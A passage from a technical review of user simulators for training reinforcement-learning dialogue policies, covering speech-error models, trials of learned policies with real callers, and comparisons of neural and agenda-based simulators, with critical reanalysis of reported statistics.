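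The type of caller used in training affected the average more than the noise level did. Training with uncooperative rather than cooperative callers lowered the average by about nine points, while training in high rather than low noise raised it by about two.

Lemon and Liu nevertheless conclude that policies trained on uncooperative users perform well with cooperative users, but not vice versa. Their table gives little support for this. With cooperative users in low noise, the policy trained on uncooperative users in the same noise scored 54.86, nearly 19 points below the 73.66 of the policy trained on cooperative users. In high noise the gap was almost 25 points, about half the score of the policy trained on cooperative users. With uncooperative users in low noise, the policy trained on cooperative users scored 14 points below the one trained on uncooperative users, but in high noise it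 scored four points higher.

The claim may refer to raw scores, since the policy trained with uncooperative callers in low noise scored higher with cooperative callers (54.86) than with the callers it had trained on (37.62). But cooperative callers are easier to serve, so almost any policy would score higher with them.

The flat distribution probably explains the poor transfer. If a caller's response doesn't depend on what the system asks, a policy can't learn which questions get answers. It can learn how long to persist before presenting results, but the right moment to stop differs for callers who do answer. Training with a more realistic uncooperative caller, who often ignores questions but answers some kinds more readily than others, might have produced a more useful policy.

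### From one act to a ranked list

Most error models introduce errors by corrupting the simulated caller's dialogue acts. Real speech recognisers often return an N-best list, which contains several hypotheses with a confidence score for each, and many error models imitate this.

The CUED Dialogue Systems Group's *Simulation*, part of the documentation for the mid-2010s Cambridge toolkit PyDial, describes a simple way to simulate speech errors. The program first draws a length for the list of possible caller acts. For each entry, it takes the caller's true act and, with probability e, corrupts it by changing the type of act, the slot or the value. One version compares the spelling of words when it chooses a replacement. The program then draws the confidence scores from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1.

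Suppose the caller's act is inform(food=Chinese). The list of hypotheses might be inform(food=Japanese) with a score of 0.5, inform(food=Chinese) with 0.3 and request(food) with 0.2. A system that uses only the top entry will search for Japanese restaurants. A POMDP system keeps both possibilities in its belief. If the caller repeats the request and the next list gives Chinese 0.5 and Japanese 0.1, the combined weights are roughly 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for Chinese and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Japanese, so Chinese is now ahead.

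This kind of error model can make the lower entries too helpful. If the program corrupts each of three entries independently with probability 0.3, the true act is missing from the whole list only 2.7% of the time. A real recogniser derives all its entries from the same sound, so when the first is wrong, the others are often wrong too. A policy trained on independent errors might therefore rely too much on the second and third entries.

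Another approach is to learn the errors from recordings. Schatzmann, Thomson and Young did this in a separate 2007 paper on error simulation, and Fazel-Zarandi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, set out the method step by step. It works on words, so the simulated caller has to produce a sentence. The program first aligns each recorded sentence with what the recogniser made of it, and counts how often each fragment of one or more words turned into each other fragment. To corrupt a new sentence, it moves from left to right and decides whether each word joins the fragment before it:

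p(join) = frequency of the fragment with the new word / frequency of the fragment without it

If "Chinese" occurs 50 times in the recordings and "Chinese food" 40 times, the program joins "food" to "Chinese" with probability 0.8. It then replaces each fragment with one that the recogniser had produced for it, in the recorded proportions. Usually the replacement is the same fragment, so there is no error. Finally, the program draws a confidence score from the recorded scores of incorrect sentences if the new sentence contains an error, and from those of correct sentences if it doesn't.

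Fazel-Zarandi's group at Amazon tested this method on 64,830 transcribed turns from MovieBot, a program for talking about films on Amazon's voice assistant. Scores drawn this way correlated at only 0.377 with the real ones. A model that also used the particular words reached 0.777. The difference could matter for training, because a policy often uses a value's confidence score to decide whether to confirm it. If the simulated scores are less informative than real ones, the policy will learn to give them too little weight.

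The group also simulated errors in the sound by synthesising the caller's sentence as speech, adding recorded background noise and running the result through a recogniser. This takes much more computation than the word-based method, and the errors were less realistic. Missing words made up 58% of the errors, compared with 33% in the real data and 31% with the word-based method. The group had raised the noise until the overall error rate matched the real data, although some real errors come from accents and other causes. With that much noise, the recogniser sometimes recognised no words.

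A stated error rate can also be misleading. When Schatzmann and Young set their simulator to confuse up to 50% of acts, the measured rate of semantic errors rose only to 30%. Two policies reported as trained "at 25% error" may therefore have been trained under quite different conditions.

### Which errors do the most harm

Policies cope better with some errors than with others. In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) used an agenda-based simulator to train policies to book cinema tickets. The policies used a neural network in place of the Q-table. The researchers varied one kind of error at a time. Some errors changed the type of act, for instance by turning a request for a film into a statement about one. Others deleted a slot, gave it a wrong value or replaced both the slot and its value.

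Raising the rate of errors in the type of act from 0 to 20% made the policies only slightly worse. Slot errors did more harm, and among these, wrong values did the most. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong value goes straight into the booking. If the system loses the name of the film, the slot is still empty and the system can ask again, but if it receives the wrong name, nothing in its record of the conversation shows the mistake. They say that this explanation still needs testing.

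With both kinds of error set to 0, 10 and 20%, the learned policies succeeded in 91%, 79% and 76% of simulated dialogues, compared with 41%, 21% and 12% for a rule-based policy. The group took this as evidence that learned policies are more robust, but the rule-based policy was a weak baseline, since it failed more than half the time even without errors. The group also tested the learned policies on the same simulator and at the same error rates used to train them. The more useful finding is that the learned policies learned to double-check values with the caller, which made dialogues slightly longer.

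Experiments with MovieBot suggest that the type of error in training affects how well a policy learns to catch misunderstandings. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues trained one policy with the sound-based errors and one with the word-based errors. Each could carry out the request, ask the caller to confirm it or ask the caller to repeat it. In 2,400 simulated dialogues with real recogniser output, the policy trained on word-based errors caught 51% of the misunderstood turns, and the other caught 41%. The word-based policy also succeeded more often, but asked more clarifying questions. Missing words may be easier to notice than wrong ones, so a policy trained mostly on missing words would have had less practice spotting plausible mistakes. When 16 colleagues tried both policies, both averaged 3.09 out of 5, but a trial this small could easily miss a difference.

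### Caution and its price

Training with errors can protect a policy because unnecessary caution usually costs less than unnecessary haste. Suppose the system has heard a value that is right with probability p, and the reward is 20 points for success minus one per turn. If the system goes ahead without checking and a wrong value means failure, it can expect 20p points. If it confirms the value, it spends one turn, and another to correct the value if it is wrong:

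20 − 1 − (1 − p) = 18 + p

Confirming is better when p is below 18/19, meaning that more than about 5% of values are wrong. A policy trained at a 25% error rate will therefore learn to confirm. If only 2% of values are wrong in use, it earns 18.98 points instead of 19.60, a loss of 0.62. A policy trained at a 2% error rate will learn not to confirm. If 25% of values are wrong in use, it earns 15 points instead of 18.75, a loss of 3.75. Because this loss is about six times as large, a designer who doesn't know the real error rate does better to overestimate it.

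Errors in training also lead the policy into states it would otherwise rarely reach, such as a conversation in which the caller has just rejected two values in a row. Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) relied on this effect in *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*. They trained the policy without errors until it stopped improving, then raised the error rate in stages. At each stage they also added reference points in the space of beliefs and ran more dialogues, so that the policy had enough practice in the new situations.

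When the system received only the single best hypothesis, policies trained with increasing speech errors did about as well as those trained without any. When it received the two best, the policy trained with errors succeeded significantly more often at high error rates. A policy trained without errors has little chance to learn how to use a second hypothesis.

Both policies were trained to maximise reward, and their average rewards in that test were broadly similar even where their success rates differed. The reward was 20 points for success minus one per turn, so the policy trained with errors must have used more turns to get its extra successes. An increase of five percentage points in the success rate offsets an average of one extra turn per dialogue.

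Schatzmann and Young trained policies with and without a 25% semantic error rate, then ran 15,000 simulated dialogues at each test setting. A successful dialogue earned 100 points, and each turn took one point off. On the hand-written simulator, the policies trained with errors scored over ten points more at high error rates than those trained without them. On the statistical simulator with no errors, the policy trained with errors did slightly worse than the one trained without them, perhaps because it was still checking values that no longer needed it.

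However, training with recognition errors did not make up for a poor simulator, because it did not prepare a policy for caller behaviour that the simulator never produced. On the statistical simulator, a carefully tuned hand-written policy did significantly better than both policies trained on the hand-written simulator, including the one trained with errors.

The value of caution also depends on how well simulated callers recover from errors. When Schatzmann and Young later tested their policies with people, errors did much less harm than the simulations had predicted. In the earlier calculation, an unconfirmed wrong value always ruins the dialogue. But a caller who asked for Chinese food and hears about a Japanese restaurant will often object. If 90% of callers notice the mistake and take three turns to correct it, then at a 25% error rate, going ahead without checking earns 15 + 0.25 ×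 0.9 × 17 = 18.83 points, slightly more than the 18.75 for confirming. A policy trained on simulated callers who can't recover in this way will keep asking real callers to confirm things they would have corrected themselves.

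## Trials of learned policies with real people

Testing a learned policy and a hand-written one on the same people shows which works better, but not how well the simulator predicted the result. To measure the sim-to-real gap, researchers need to score the same policy both in the simulator and with real people, using the same task and measure. Groups at Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt and Cambridge published most of the early trials and usually reported only the comparison between policies.

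### A policy learned from recordings

One of the earliest trials, from 2006, used TownInfo, a spoken system for finding hotels, bars and restaurants. In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson had 18 people carry out ten tasks each, five with a learned policy and five with a hand-written one. Both policies used the same speech recogniser, voice, database and on-screen map, and half the participants used the learned policy first. After each dialogue, participants wrote down the name of the venue and said whether it matched what they were looking for. By this measure, they completed 81.8% of tasks with the learned policy and 67.6% with the hand-written one. The learned policy also took fewer system turns on average, 11.6 compared with 14.9.

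The group learned this policy from the Communicator recordings of flight bookings, not from a simulator. *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008) describes the method in full. It combines reinforcement learning with a second model, trained to imitate the recorded systems, that steers the policy away from actions for which the recordings contain too little evidence. The method represents the state of a conversation in such detail that 61% of the recorded system turns took place in a state that occurred only once. The group then used a simulator to test the finished policy. TownInfo therefore can't show that training on a simulator produces policies that work with people. At most, it can show whether a simulated test predicted the human result.

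The group used a simple translation to move the policy from flights to restaurants. When the policy chose to ask for the destination city, TownInfo asked for the type of food. The departure date became the price range, and the departure time became the location. The group marked the fourth slot, the city of origin, as already filled. The learned policy did not control the opening question, "How can I help you?"

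In simulation, the learned policy had earned 37% more reward than the best Communicator system. With people, it earned 23.8% more than TownInfo's hand-written policy. Both results favor the learned policy, and Lemon and colleagues called them consistent. But the tasks and baselines differed, and the Communicator systems had earned their scores with real callers, while the learned policy had earned its score with a simulator. The difference between the two percentages therefore does not measure the gap between simulated and real performance. Henderson and colleagues later cited the trial as showing that their simulated measures correlate strongly with task completion by real users, but the trial compared only two policies, and the 2006 paper does not report a correlation.

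The reported rewards also don't quite match the other figures. The reward was 100 points for a completed task minus one per system turn, so the averages should be 81.8 − 11.6 = 70.2 for the learned policy and 67.6 − 14.9 = 52.7 for the hand-written one. The paper gives 74.9 and 60.5, which still puts the learned policy ahead. Missing questionnaire answers could explain the discrepancy, since neither completion rate corresponds to a whole number of successes in 90 dialogues.

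Part of the learned policy's advantage came from skipping slots. The hand-written policy kept returning to any empty slot, which caused trouble for users whose speech was often misrecognised. The learned policy could move on and search with the information it had. This worked well partly because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so a search without the user's price range would still return at most six names. With 600 restaurants, it could return a list far too long to use. Lemon and colleagues note this limitation and add that designers could write slot-skipping into a better baseline.

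Participants completed more tasks in less time with the learned policy than with the hand-written one, but they didn't like it any better. They rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 on whether it was easy to get the information, whether the system behaved as expected and whether they would use it regularly. The learned policy averaged 2.67 and the hand-written one 2.75, a difference that was not significant.

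### One policy, scored in simulation and with people

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained a policy on a simulator and scored it by the same reward in simulation and with real people. Their system helped a driver find music by genre, artist, album or song title. The policy decided when to stop asking questions and present the matches, and whether to read them aloud or list them on a screen.

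No such system existed yet, so the data came from a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which hidden human operators play the part of the machine. Six operators served 21 people. Rieser and Lemon built two simulators from these recordings. The training simulator groups similar system acts and samples the user's response from all the responses users gave to any act in the group. The test simulator is a bigram model that gives every response at least a small probability. The test simulator counts as held-out, but both simulators were built from the same small set of recordings.

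The baseline imitated the average wizard. Rieser and Lemon found no pattern in when the wizards presented results, so the baseline presented them at random, 48% of the time. It read out up to three matches and showed longer lists on the screen, however long they were. A rule against showing more than about 15 titles would have improved it a great deal.

Seventeen people then completed 204 dialogues, half with each policy, while counting objects in a driving simulation. They typed instead of speaking because Rieser and Lemon did not want speech recognition errors to affect the ratings.

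| | Learned, simulated | Learned, people | Baseline, simulated | Baseline, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System turns | 5.9 | 5.07 | 8.42 | 5.86 |
| Titles on screen | 11.2 | 8.73 | 61.37 | 52.2 |
| Reward | 44.06 | 37.62 | −1,741.3 | −628.2 |

The learned policy's reward was only 6.44 points lower with real users than in simulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rieser and Lemon concluded that the policy transfers well to real settings.

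However, a test that finds no significant difference has not shown that two scores are the same. It may simply have had too little data to detect a difference. The rewards had a standard deviation of 51.5 over 500 simulated dialogues and 60.7 over 102 real ones, so the standard error of the difference is

√(51.5²/500 + 60.7²/102) ≈ 6.4

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from a score 6 points higher with people than in simulation to one 19 points lower. Under this reward each turn lowers the score by 20.2 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with a loss nearly as large as the penalty for one extra turn per dialogue. The true interval is probably wider, because the 102 dialogues came from only 17 people. To show equivalence, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, say 10 points, and then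 show that the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero.

Similar average rewards can also hide differences that cancel out. The learned policy's dialogues were 0.83 turns shorter with people than with the simulator, which adds about 17 points to the reward. The total still fell by six points, so the other parts of the reward must have fallen by about 23. The policy also had an advantage with real users because they typed their input, which contained little worse than spelling mistakes, while the simulator treated 30% of the user's utterances as misunderstood.

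The baseline's reward rose by more than 1,100 points when real users replaced the simulator. Rieser and Lemon found that the baseline's dialogues were shorter mainly because real users gave the most specific detail first. The simulated user mostly answered whatever the system asked, in a default order. Specific details also shorten the list of matches. In the sample dialogues, asking for blues leaves 175 titles, while asking for the song "Polly" leaves two.

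The shorter lists probably account for most of the change. The baseline took 2.56 fewer turns, which was worth 52 points, and task completion can add at most 118. The remaining 900 or more points must come from the penalty for long lists, which grows with the square of the excess. One real user saw all 175 blues titles on the screen. That dialogue scored −6,577, and its seven turns accounted for only 141 of the points lost.

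The simulator misrepresented the order in which people give information, which was an important error. The learned policy's score barely changed because the policy was less sensitive to this error, presenting results as soon as the list was short enough, whichever detail had shortened it. This is evidence that the policy is robust, but not that the simulator is accurate. The simulator also exaggerated the benefit of learning. The learned policy beat the baseline by 1,785 points in simulation but by 666 with people.

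Rieser and Lemon summarise these advantages as 50 times more reward in simulation and almost 18 times more with people. Such ratios mean little when one score is negative. The figure of 18 appears to be the difference between the two policies' rewards divided by the learned policy's reward, 665.8 / 37.6 = 17.7. The same calculation gives 41 for the simulation, not 50. If the learned policy had averaged only 1 point with people, this calculation would have rated it 629 times better than the baseline.

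The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1,000 points to every dialogue's reward wouldn't change which policy is best or by how much, but it would make the learned policy's reward with people 2.8 times the baseline's. The users' ratings are easier to interpret. On a seven-point scale, users rated the learned policy higher on all five questions, by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and all the differences were significant.

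### Two dialogue managers, four policies

The 2008 Cambridge trial tested spoken dialogues in noise, mainly with the Hidden Information State (HIS) system, a POMDP dialogue manager that groups similar user goals so that it can keep a probability for each group. Gašić and colleagues trained its policy on an agenda-based simulator, raising the noise in stages. They compared this policy with a hand-written one for the same manager, and with a learned and a hand-written policy for an older MDP-based manager.

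The 36 participants, all native British speakers, looked for hotels, bars and restaurants in an invented town called Jasonville. The group mixed noise into the microphone signal at three levels and also played it in the participants' headphones so they would know conditions were noisy. Each policy handled 108 of the 432 dialogues. A dialogue counted as fully completed if the system gave the right venue and every detail the participant asked for, or correctly said that no such venue existed.

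| Policy | Right venue | Full completion | Turns to full completion | Success reported by callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, hand-written | 68.5% | 64.8% | 5.9 | 78% |
| MDP, learned | 70.4% | 65.7% | 6.2 | 78% |
| POMDP, hand-written | 74.1% | 63.9% | 8.6 | 71% |
| POMDP, learned | 84.3% | 78.7% | 6.4 | 83% |

With the POMDP manager, the learned policy's task completion rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than the hand-written policy's, and it took fewer turns. If the dialogues were independent and the policies equally good, a difference this large would occur about once in 40 trials. This is reasonably good evidence that a policy trained on a simulator can outperform a hand-written one with real users. However, the hand-written policy may have been a weak baseline, since it took the most turns of the four policies. The learned POMDP policy also scored 14 points higher than the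 hand-written policy of the MDP manager, which the group had spent considerable effort tuning, but that difference includes the benefit of tracking beliefs.

Learning barely improved the MDP manager, adding less than one point. A trial that compared only the learned and hand-written versions of this manager would have seemed to show that learning did not improve on hand-written rules.

The gap between simulated and real performance can't be calculated from this trial, because the simulated results are curves of success and reward at different error rates, while the human results are averages over all three noise levels. The group wanted to plot human success against noise, but estimated that this would take at least ten times as much data. The trial had already taken about 30 person-days, including transcription and analysis.

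The callers' own reports of success correlated only weakly with the measured results. Gašić and colleagues thought the callers were unsure what counted as success, partly because they did not actually need a restaurant. They recommended collecting such ratings from live systems.

### Stuck in a loop

A learned policy did much worse than a hand-written one in a trial that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues published in 2010. Their spoken system booked flights, hotels and rental cars, and 32 native English speakers each carried out two tasks with each of three policies. The simulator, which contained no recorded data, used hand-written rules to generate coherent answers and then corrupted some of the answers.

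The fully learned policy succeeded in 62% of dialogues and the hand-written one in 94%. In some states, the learned policy chose an action that left the state unchanged, so it would have repeated that action forever. The researchers stopped these dialogues by hand after three repetitions. This made the least successful policy look like the quickest, with 12.2 system turns per booking against 16.6 for the hand-written one.

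The loops are surprising because training had penalised such repetition by ten points each time. The published settings suggest a possible reason, though Cuayáhuitl and colleagues do not offer it themselves. Every reward was zero or negative, and every entry in the Q-tables started at zero. An action that the program had never tried in some state therefore kept a value of zero, while the actions it had tried usually had negative values. If a real caller led the system into a state that was rare in training, the policy would choose an untried action. During training, a bad result would have lowered that action's value and ended the loop, but the table no longer changed during the trial. If this explanation is right, the failure came from too little training in situations that real callers produced, not from simulator exploitation.

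The simulator corrupted 20% of the keywords in users' answers, while the recogniser got 29% wrong with real speakers. The simulator also assigned low, medium and high confidence levels at random and equally often, unlike the real recogniser.

A third policy learned under hand-written rules that limited the actions it could choose in each state. For example, it could not apologise for a misunderstanding when the recogniser had been fairly confident. This policy succeeded 95% of the time, about as often as the hand-written policy, and used 9% fewer system turns. Participants rated it highest overall, though not significantly above the hand-written policy. Without the restrictions, the learned policy failed in more than a third of dialogues.

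### Test callers and the public

The participants in all these trials were given tasks to complete. The Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 tested systems on callers with assigned tasks and then on members of the public. The systems gave bus times in Pittsburgh, where the public transport authority already passed its evening and night-time calls to an automated system called Let's Go. Four teams entered, including the one that ran Let's Go.

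*Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, by Thomson, Yu and colleagues, describes another POMDP system, which Cambridge entered in the challenge. It tracked beliefs statistically, but its policy was hand-written. If a value's probability fell in a middle range, the system asked the user to confirm it. Otherwise it asked for the departure point, the destination and the time, in that order. The group planned to try a learned policy later. The results therefore don't measure how well reinforcement learning works, but they show how far performance can fall without training the policy on a simulator.

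In development tests on an agenda-based simulator, the system succeeded in nearly 100% of dialogues at low error rates. In the challenge's controlled tests, it succeeded in 67 of 75 calls, or 89.3%, compared with 64.8% for the existing system. The drop of about ten points from simulation is an upper estimate of the effect of moving to real users, because the recogniser got about a third of the words wrong in the real calls, and simulated success also fell as errors increased. The two systems also used different recognisers, so the difference in their success rates can't be attributed to the policy alone.

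*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, reports how the systems performed with callers from the public. It identifies them only by number, but system 3 is almost certainly the Cambridge one, because it had 75 control calls and a success rate of 89.4%. The control callers were mostly dialogue researchers from around the world. The live callers were people in Pittsburgh in July and August 2010, and the systems took turns answering them for two days at a time. System 2 had performed poorly in the control tests and did not go live.

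| System | Success, control | Success, live | Words misrecognised, control | Words misrecognised, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

Between the control tests and the live tests, system 3 lost about 25 points, while system 4 lost fewer than three. System 3 led by 15 points in the control tests and system 4 led by 7 in the live tests, and chance would not easily explain either lead. A team that relied on the control tests would have deployed the system that did worse in live use. For the Cambridge system, performance fell more than twice as much when the public replaced researchers as when researchers replaced the simulator.

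The system also failed in different ways with the public. In the control tests, most failures were wrong schedules, which made up 9% of all calls. With the public, wrong schedules fell to about 3%, but the system wrongly told 18% of callers that it had no such bus or did not cover their route, and another 14% of calls ended without any information. Black and colleagues counted every call without information as a failure, although some callers might have hung up because their bus had arrived.

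They attribute much of the change to speech recognition. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably led the public to give short answers that were easy to recognise. System 3 gave callers more freedom and confirmed less often. This made its calls the fastest, but it had more trouble recognising the public's speech than the researchers'. Researchers who build such systems may speak to them clearly regardless of the prompt.

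Most simulators, including the one Cambridge used here, have a preset error rate that does not depend on how the system phrases its questions. Training on them therefore does little to favor policies that ask narrow questions. The 2005 policies, for example, opened by asking for four slots at once.

### Paid callers online

If members of the public behave so differently from researchers, it matters who stands in for the public in a trial. In *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2011), Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues compared 140 paid American callers, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, with 17 paid callers recruited in Cambridge. The Americans rang a free number. Both groups looked for restaurants using three versions of the HIS system.

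Online callers cost 20 cents a call instead of 80 and did not take weeks to recruit. They made a median of two calls each, compared with 20 for the Cambridge group. But a few online callers made more than 40, so the online ratings may reflect a handful of people's opinions.

The versions differed in how many recognition hypotheses the dialogue manager received and in whether a template or a learned component chose the wording, so the trial did not compare a learned dialogue policy with a hand-written one. Jurčíček and colleagues wanted to know whether the online and Cambridge groups would rank the versions in the same order. When they judged success by what callers had actually asked for in each dialogue, the version with learned wording had the highest success rate in both groups, at 55.9% online and 55.7% in Cambridge. The version with templates and a full list of hypotheses had the lowest,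 at 44.8% and 42.0%.

The versions ranked differently on other measures of success. When callers judged success themselves, the version with learned wording came last in both groups, at 56.2% and 60.4%, and a different version came first in each. When the researchers scored dialogues against the assigned task, the same version came first in both groups, but the order of the other two differed. Success rates also depended on the measure. For the same 403 online calls to one version, the rate was 64.3% by the callers' own reports, 44.8% when scored against what they had asked for, and 28.8% when scored against the assigned task. In a check of 30 dialogues, callers who reported failure were always right, but many who reported success were wrong.

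Jurčíček and colleagues concluded that the results from the two groups were indistinguishable. The data don't fully support this, because how closely the groups agreed depends on the measure. The comparison also doesn't show whether either group resembles the public, since both worked through assigned tasks.

Online recruitment made larger trials possible. In *Real user evaluation of a POMDP spoken dialogue system*, Crook, Keizer and colleagues (2014) collected 2,193 calls from 85 people to compare a hand-made and an automatic way of compressing the HIS system's beliefs. Larger trials make comparisons between two systems more precise, but researchers can't measure the gap between performance with simulated and real users unless they also run both systems on a simulator and score them in the same way.

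### What researchers tried and what they published

Most published trials favour the learned policy. *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2010) tested a learned policy that chose between technical and everyday names for things according to how much the user seemed to know. It raised task completion by 15.1% compared with a hand-written policy that also adapted to the user. The published record would be too optimistic if groups were less likely to write up trials in which learning didn't help.

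The trials were also too small to measure modest gains reliably. With about 100 dialogues per policy and success rates around 70 or 75%, a difference has to reach 12 or 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. If learning improved success by five points, only about one trial in eight would show a significant gain, and that gain would be at least two and a half times the true improvement. The gains in the TownInfo and HIS trials were 14.2 and 14.8 points, not far above the minimum. They may be accurate, but gains of this size would also be expected if the true improvements were small and only significant results were reported.

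There is no direct evidence of how many trials went unpublished. Researchers published some bad results, such as the infinite loops and the learned MDP policy that gained less than a point, but both appeared in papers whose main result was positive. They are therefore weak evidence that a trial with only bad results would have been published. The trials were also not independent of one another. Oliver Lemon co-wrote the TownInfo, music-player, travel-booking and technical-names papers, and the HIS trial came from the Cambridge group that built the system.

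Groups also chose which policies to try on people. Rieser and Lemon describe this as a step in their method, in which policies go to real users once they are good enough in simulation. This is sensible because trials are expensive, but it means the evidence covers only policies that did well in simulation. Any policy that people would have liked but that scored poorly in simulation went untested with real users.

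Of these trials, only the music player trial reports scores on the same scale for the same learned policy with both simulated and real users. The bus system allows a rougher comparison for a hand-written policy.

| Trial | Origin of the policy | People and input | In simulation | With people | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TownInfo, 2006 (Lemon and colleagues) | Recorded dialogues | 18, speech | 37% more reward than the best Communicator system | 81.8% perceived completion; hand-written 67.6% | Two policies compared |
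| HIS, 2008 (Gašić and colleagues) | Agenda-based simulator | 36, speech | Curves by error rate | 78.7% full completion; hand-written 63.9% | Policies compared |
| Travel booking, 2010 (Cuayáhuitl and colleagues) | Simulator with hand-written rules | 32, speech | No success rate in the trial paper | 62% success; hand-written 94%; learned with restrictions 95% | Policies compared |
| Music player, 2011 (Rieser and Lemon) | Simulator fitted to Wizard-of-Oz data | 17, typing | Reward 44.06; baseline −1,741.3 | Reward 37.62; baseline −628.2 | Gap, and two policies compared |
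| Bus times, control tests, 2010 (Thomson and colleagues) | Hand-written | Mostly researchers, speech | Nearly 100% success at low error rates | 89.3% success; existing system 64.8% | Rough gap for a hand-written policy |
| Bus times, live, 2010 (Black and colleagues) | Hand-written (system 3) | Public, speech | Same simulated test | 64.6% success; existing system 60.3% | Difference between test callers and the public |
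| Restaurants, 2011 (Jurčíček and colleagues) | Three versions of HIS | 140 online and 17 local, speech | None reported | 44.8–55.9% online; 42.0–55.7% local | Two groups of paid callers compared |

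## Which simulators produced policies that real users preferred

Most trials with real users compared a learned policy with a hand-written one, which gives little guidance on how to build the simulator. To compare simulators, researchers have to train policies on different ones, keep everything else the same and test the policies with real users. Few groups have done this. Nearly all of them used a single task, finding a restaurant, and none tested more than seven trained systems with people.

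### A neural simulator and an agenda

*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) compared an agenda-based simulator with a neural network trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues to imitate callers.

A program still draws a goal for the neural simulator at the start of each dialogue. The goal includes a type of food with probability 0.66, an area with probability 0.62 and a price range with probability 0.58, plus details to ask for, such as a phone number. After each system turn, the program makes a list of yes-or-no features that record what the system has just done, which requests it has not answered, which constraints it has got wrong and which constraints the user has. One network condenses all the lists so far into a summary. A second network uses the summary to write the user's reply word by word, with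 placeholders for values.

Suppose the user wants a Spanish restaurant in the north and the system offers one in the south. The feature for a wrong area switches to 1, the network might output "no, in the AREA", and the program replaces AREA with "north". The network samples from likely words, so the same situation can produce different replies.

The recordings gave only the final goal of each call, although many callers had changed their minds after hearing that no restaurant matched. The group therefore worked backwards from the last turn to estimate what each caller wanted at each point. If a caller asked for Eritrean food and settled for Spanish, the estimated goal in the early turns was Eritrean food. These estimates let the simulator also change its goal when no restaurant matched.

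The group trained five policies on each simulator, each from a different random start and for 4,000 dialogues, and tested every policy for 1,000 dialogues on both. The average success rates were:

| Trained on | Tested on the neural simulator | Tested on the agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based | 45.5% | 99.5% |

The policies trained on the agenda-based simulator failed more than half the time on the neural one. Policies trained on the neural simulator succeeded 97.3% of the time on the agenda-based one after 1,000 training dialogues, but only 94.0% after 4,000, and the decline appeared in all five runs. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the policies were learning to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings, though they do not describe what the policies did.

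Paid callers recruited online then tested four policies, holding about 250 dialogues with each and reporting whether they had succeeded. The paper gives no margins of error. The 95% margins in the table were calculated as if all the dialogues were independent.

| Trained on | Chosen as the best on | Success there | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, 4,000 dialogues | Neural | 98.0% | 91.8% ± 3.4 |
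| Neural, 1,000 dialogues | Agenda-based | 99.9% | 93.4% ± 3.1 |
| Agenda-based, 4,000 dialogues | Neural | 71.5% | 90.0% ± 3.7 |
| Agenda-based, 4,000 dialogues | Agenda-based | 99.9% | 88.5% ± 4.0 |

Pooling the two policies from each simulator gives 92.6% for neural training and 89.3% for agenda-based training. The difference of about 3.4 points is suggestive but not conclusive, because its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 7. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would have required about 1,150 dialogues per simulator instead of 500.

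The difference was far larger in simulation, with the two kinds of policy 51 points apart on average when tested on the neural simulator. The agenda-trained policies succeeded much more often with real callers than with the neural simulator, partly because every task given to the callers had an answer, so nobody had to change a goal midway. The callers also judged their own success, and callers tend to be generous.

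In both pairs, the policy that had done best on the other simulator did better with people. Kreyssig and colleagues took this as a sign that overfitting to a simulator also hurts real performance. But the differences are about 1.5 points each, and both would fall in the predicted direction by chance one time in four. The best policy had also trained for a quarter as long as the others.

The neural simulator produced sentences, which the system's language understanding component had to turn back into dialogue acts, so the policies trained on it were exposed to that component's mistakes. The agenda-based simulator produced dialogue acts directly. Some of the advantage of neural training may have come from this extra noise rather than from how the simulator behaved.

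### Six simulators for one task

*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports the most informative experiment of this kind, because it separated the simulated user's choice of dialogue act from the wording. Three of its simulators chose acts with an agenda and hand-written rules, and the other three used a neural network trained on 1,310 recorded dialogues. In each group, one simulator filled in human-written templates and another retrieved a real user's sentence from the recordings. The third agenda-based simulator used a small network to generate a sentence for each act, while the third learned simulator generated its sentences end to end, with no separate step for choosing an act.

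The group trained one system on each simulator and ran every system against every simulator for 200 dialogues. About 100 paid online workers then tried each system and said whether it had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half. Separately, ten volunteers read dialogues between each simulator and a rule-based system, and rated the simulated users.

| Training simulator | Readers' rating of the simulator | Success on it | Success on the other five | Problems solved, people | Satisfaction, people |
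|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% ± 6 | 4.29 |
| Agenda, retrieved | 3.74 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% ± 5 | 4.52 |
| Agenda, generated | 3.36 | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% ± 5 | 4.38 |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% ± 7 | 3.87 |
| Learned, retrieved | 4.01 | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% ± 5 | 4.23 |
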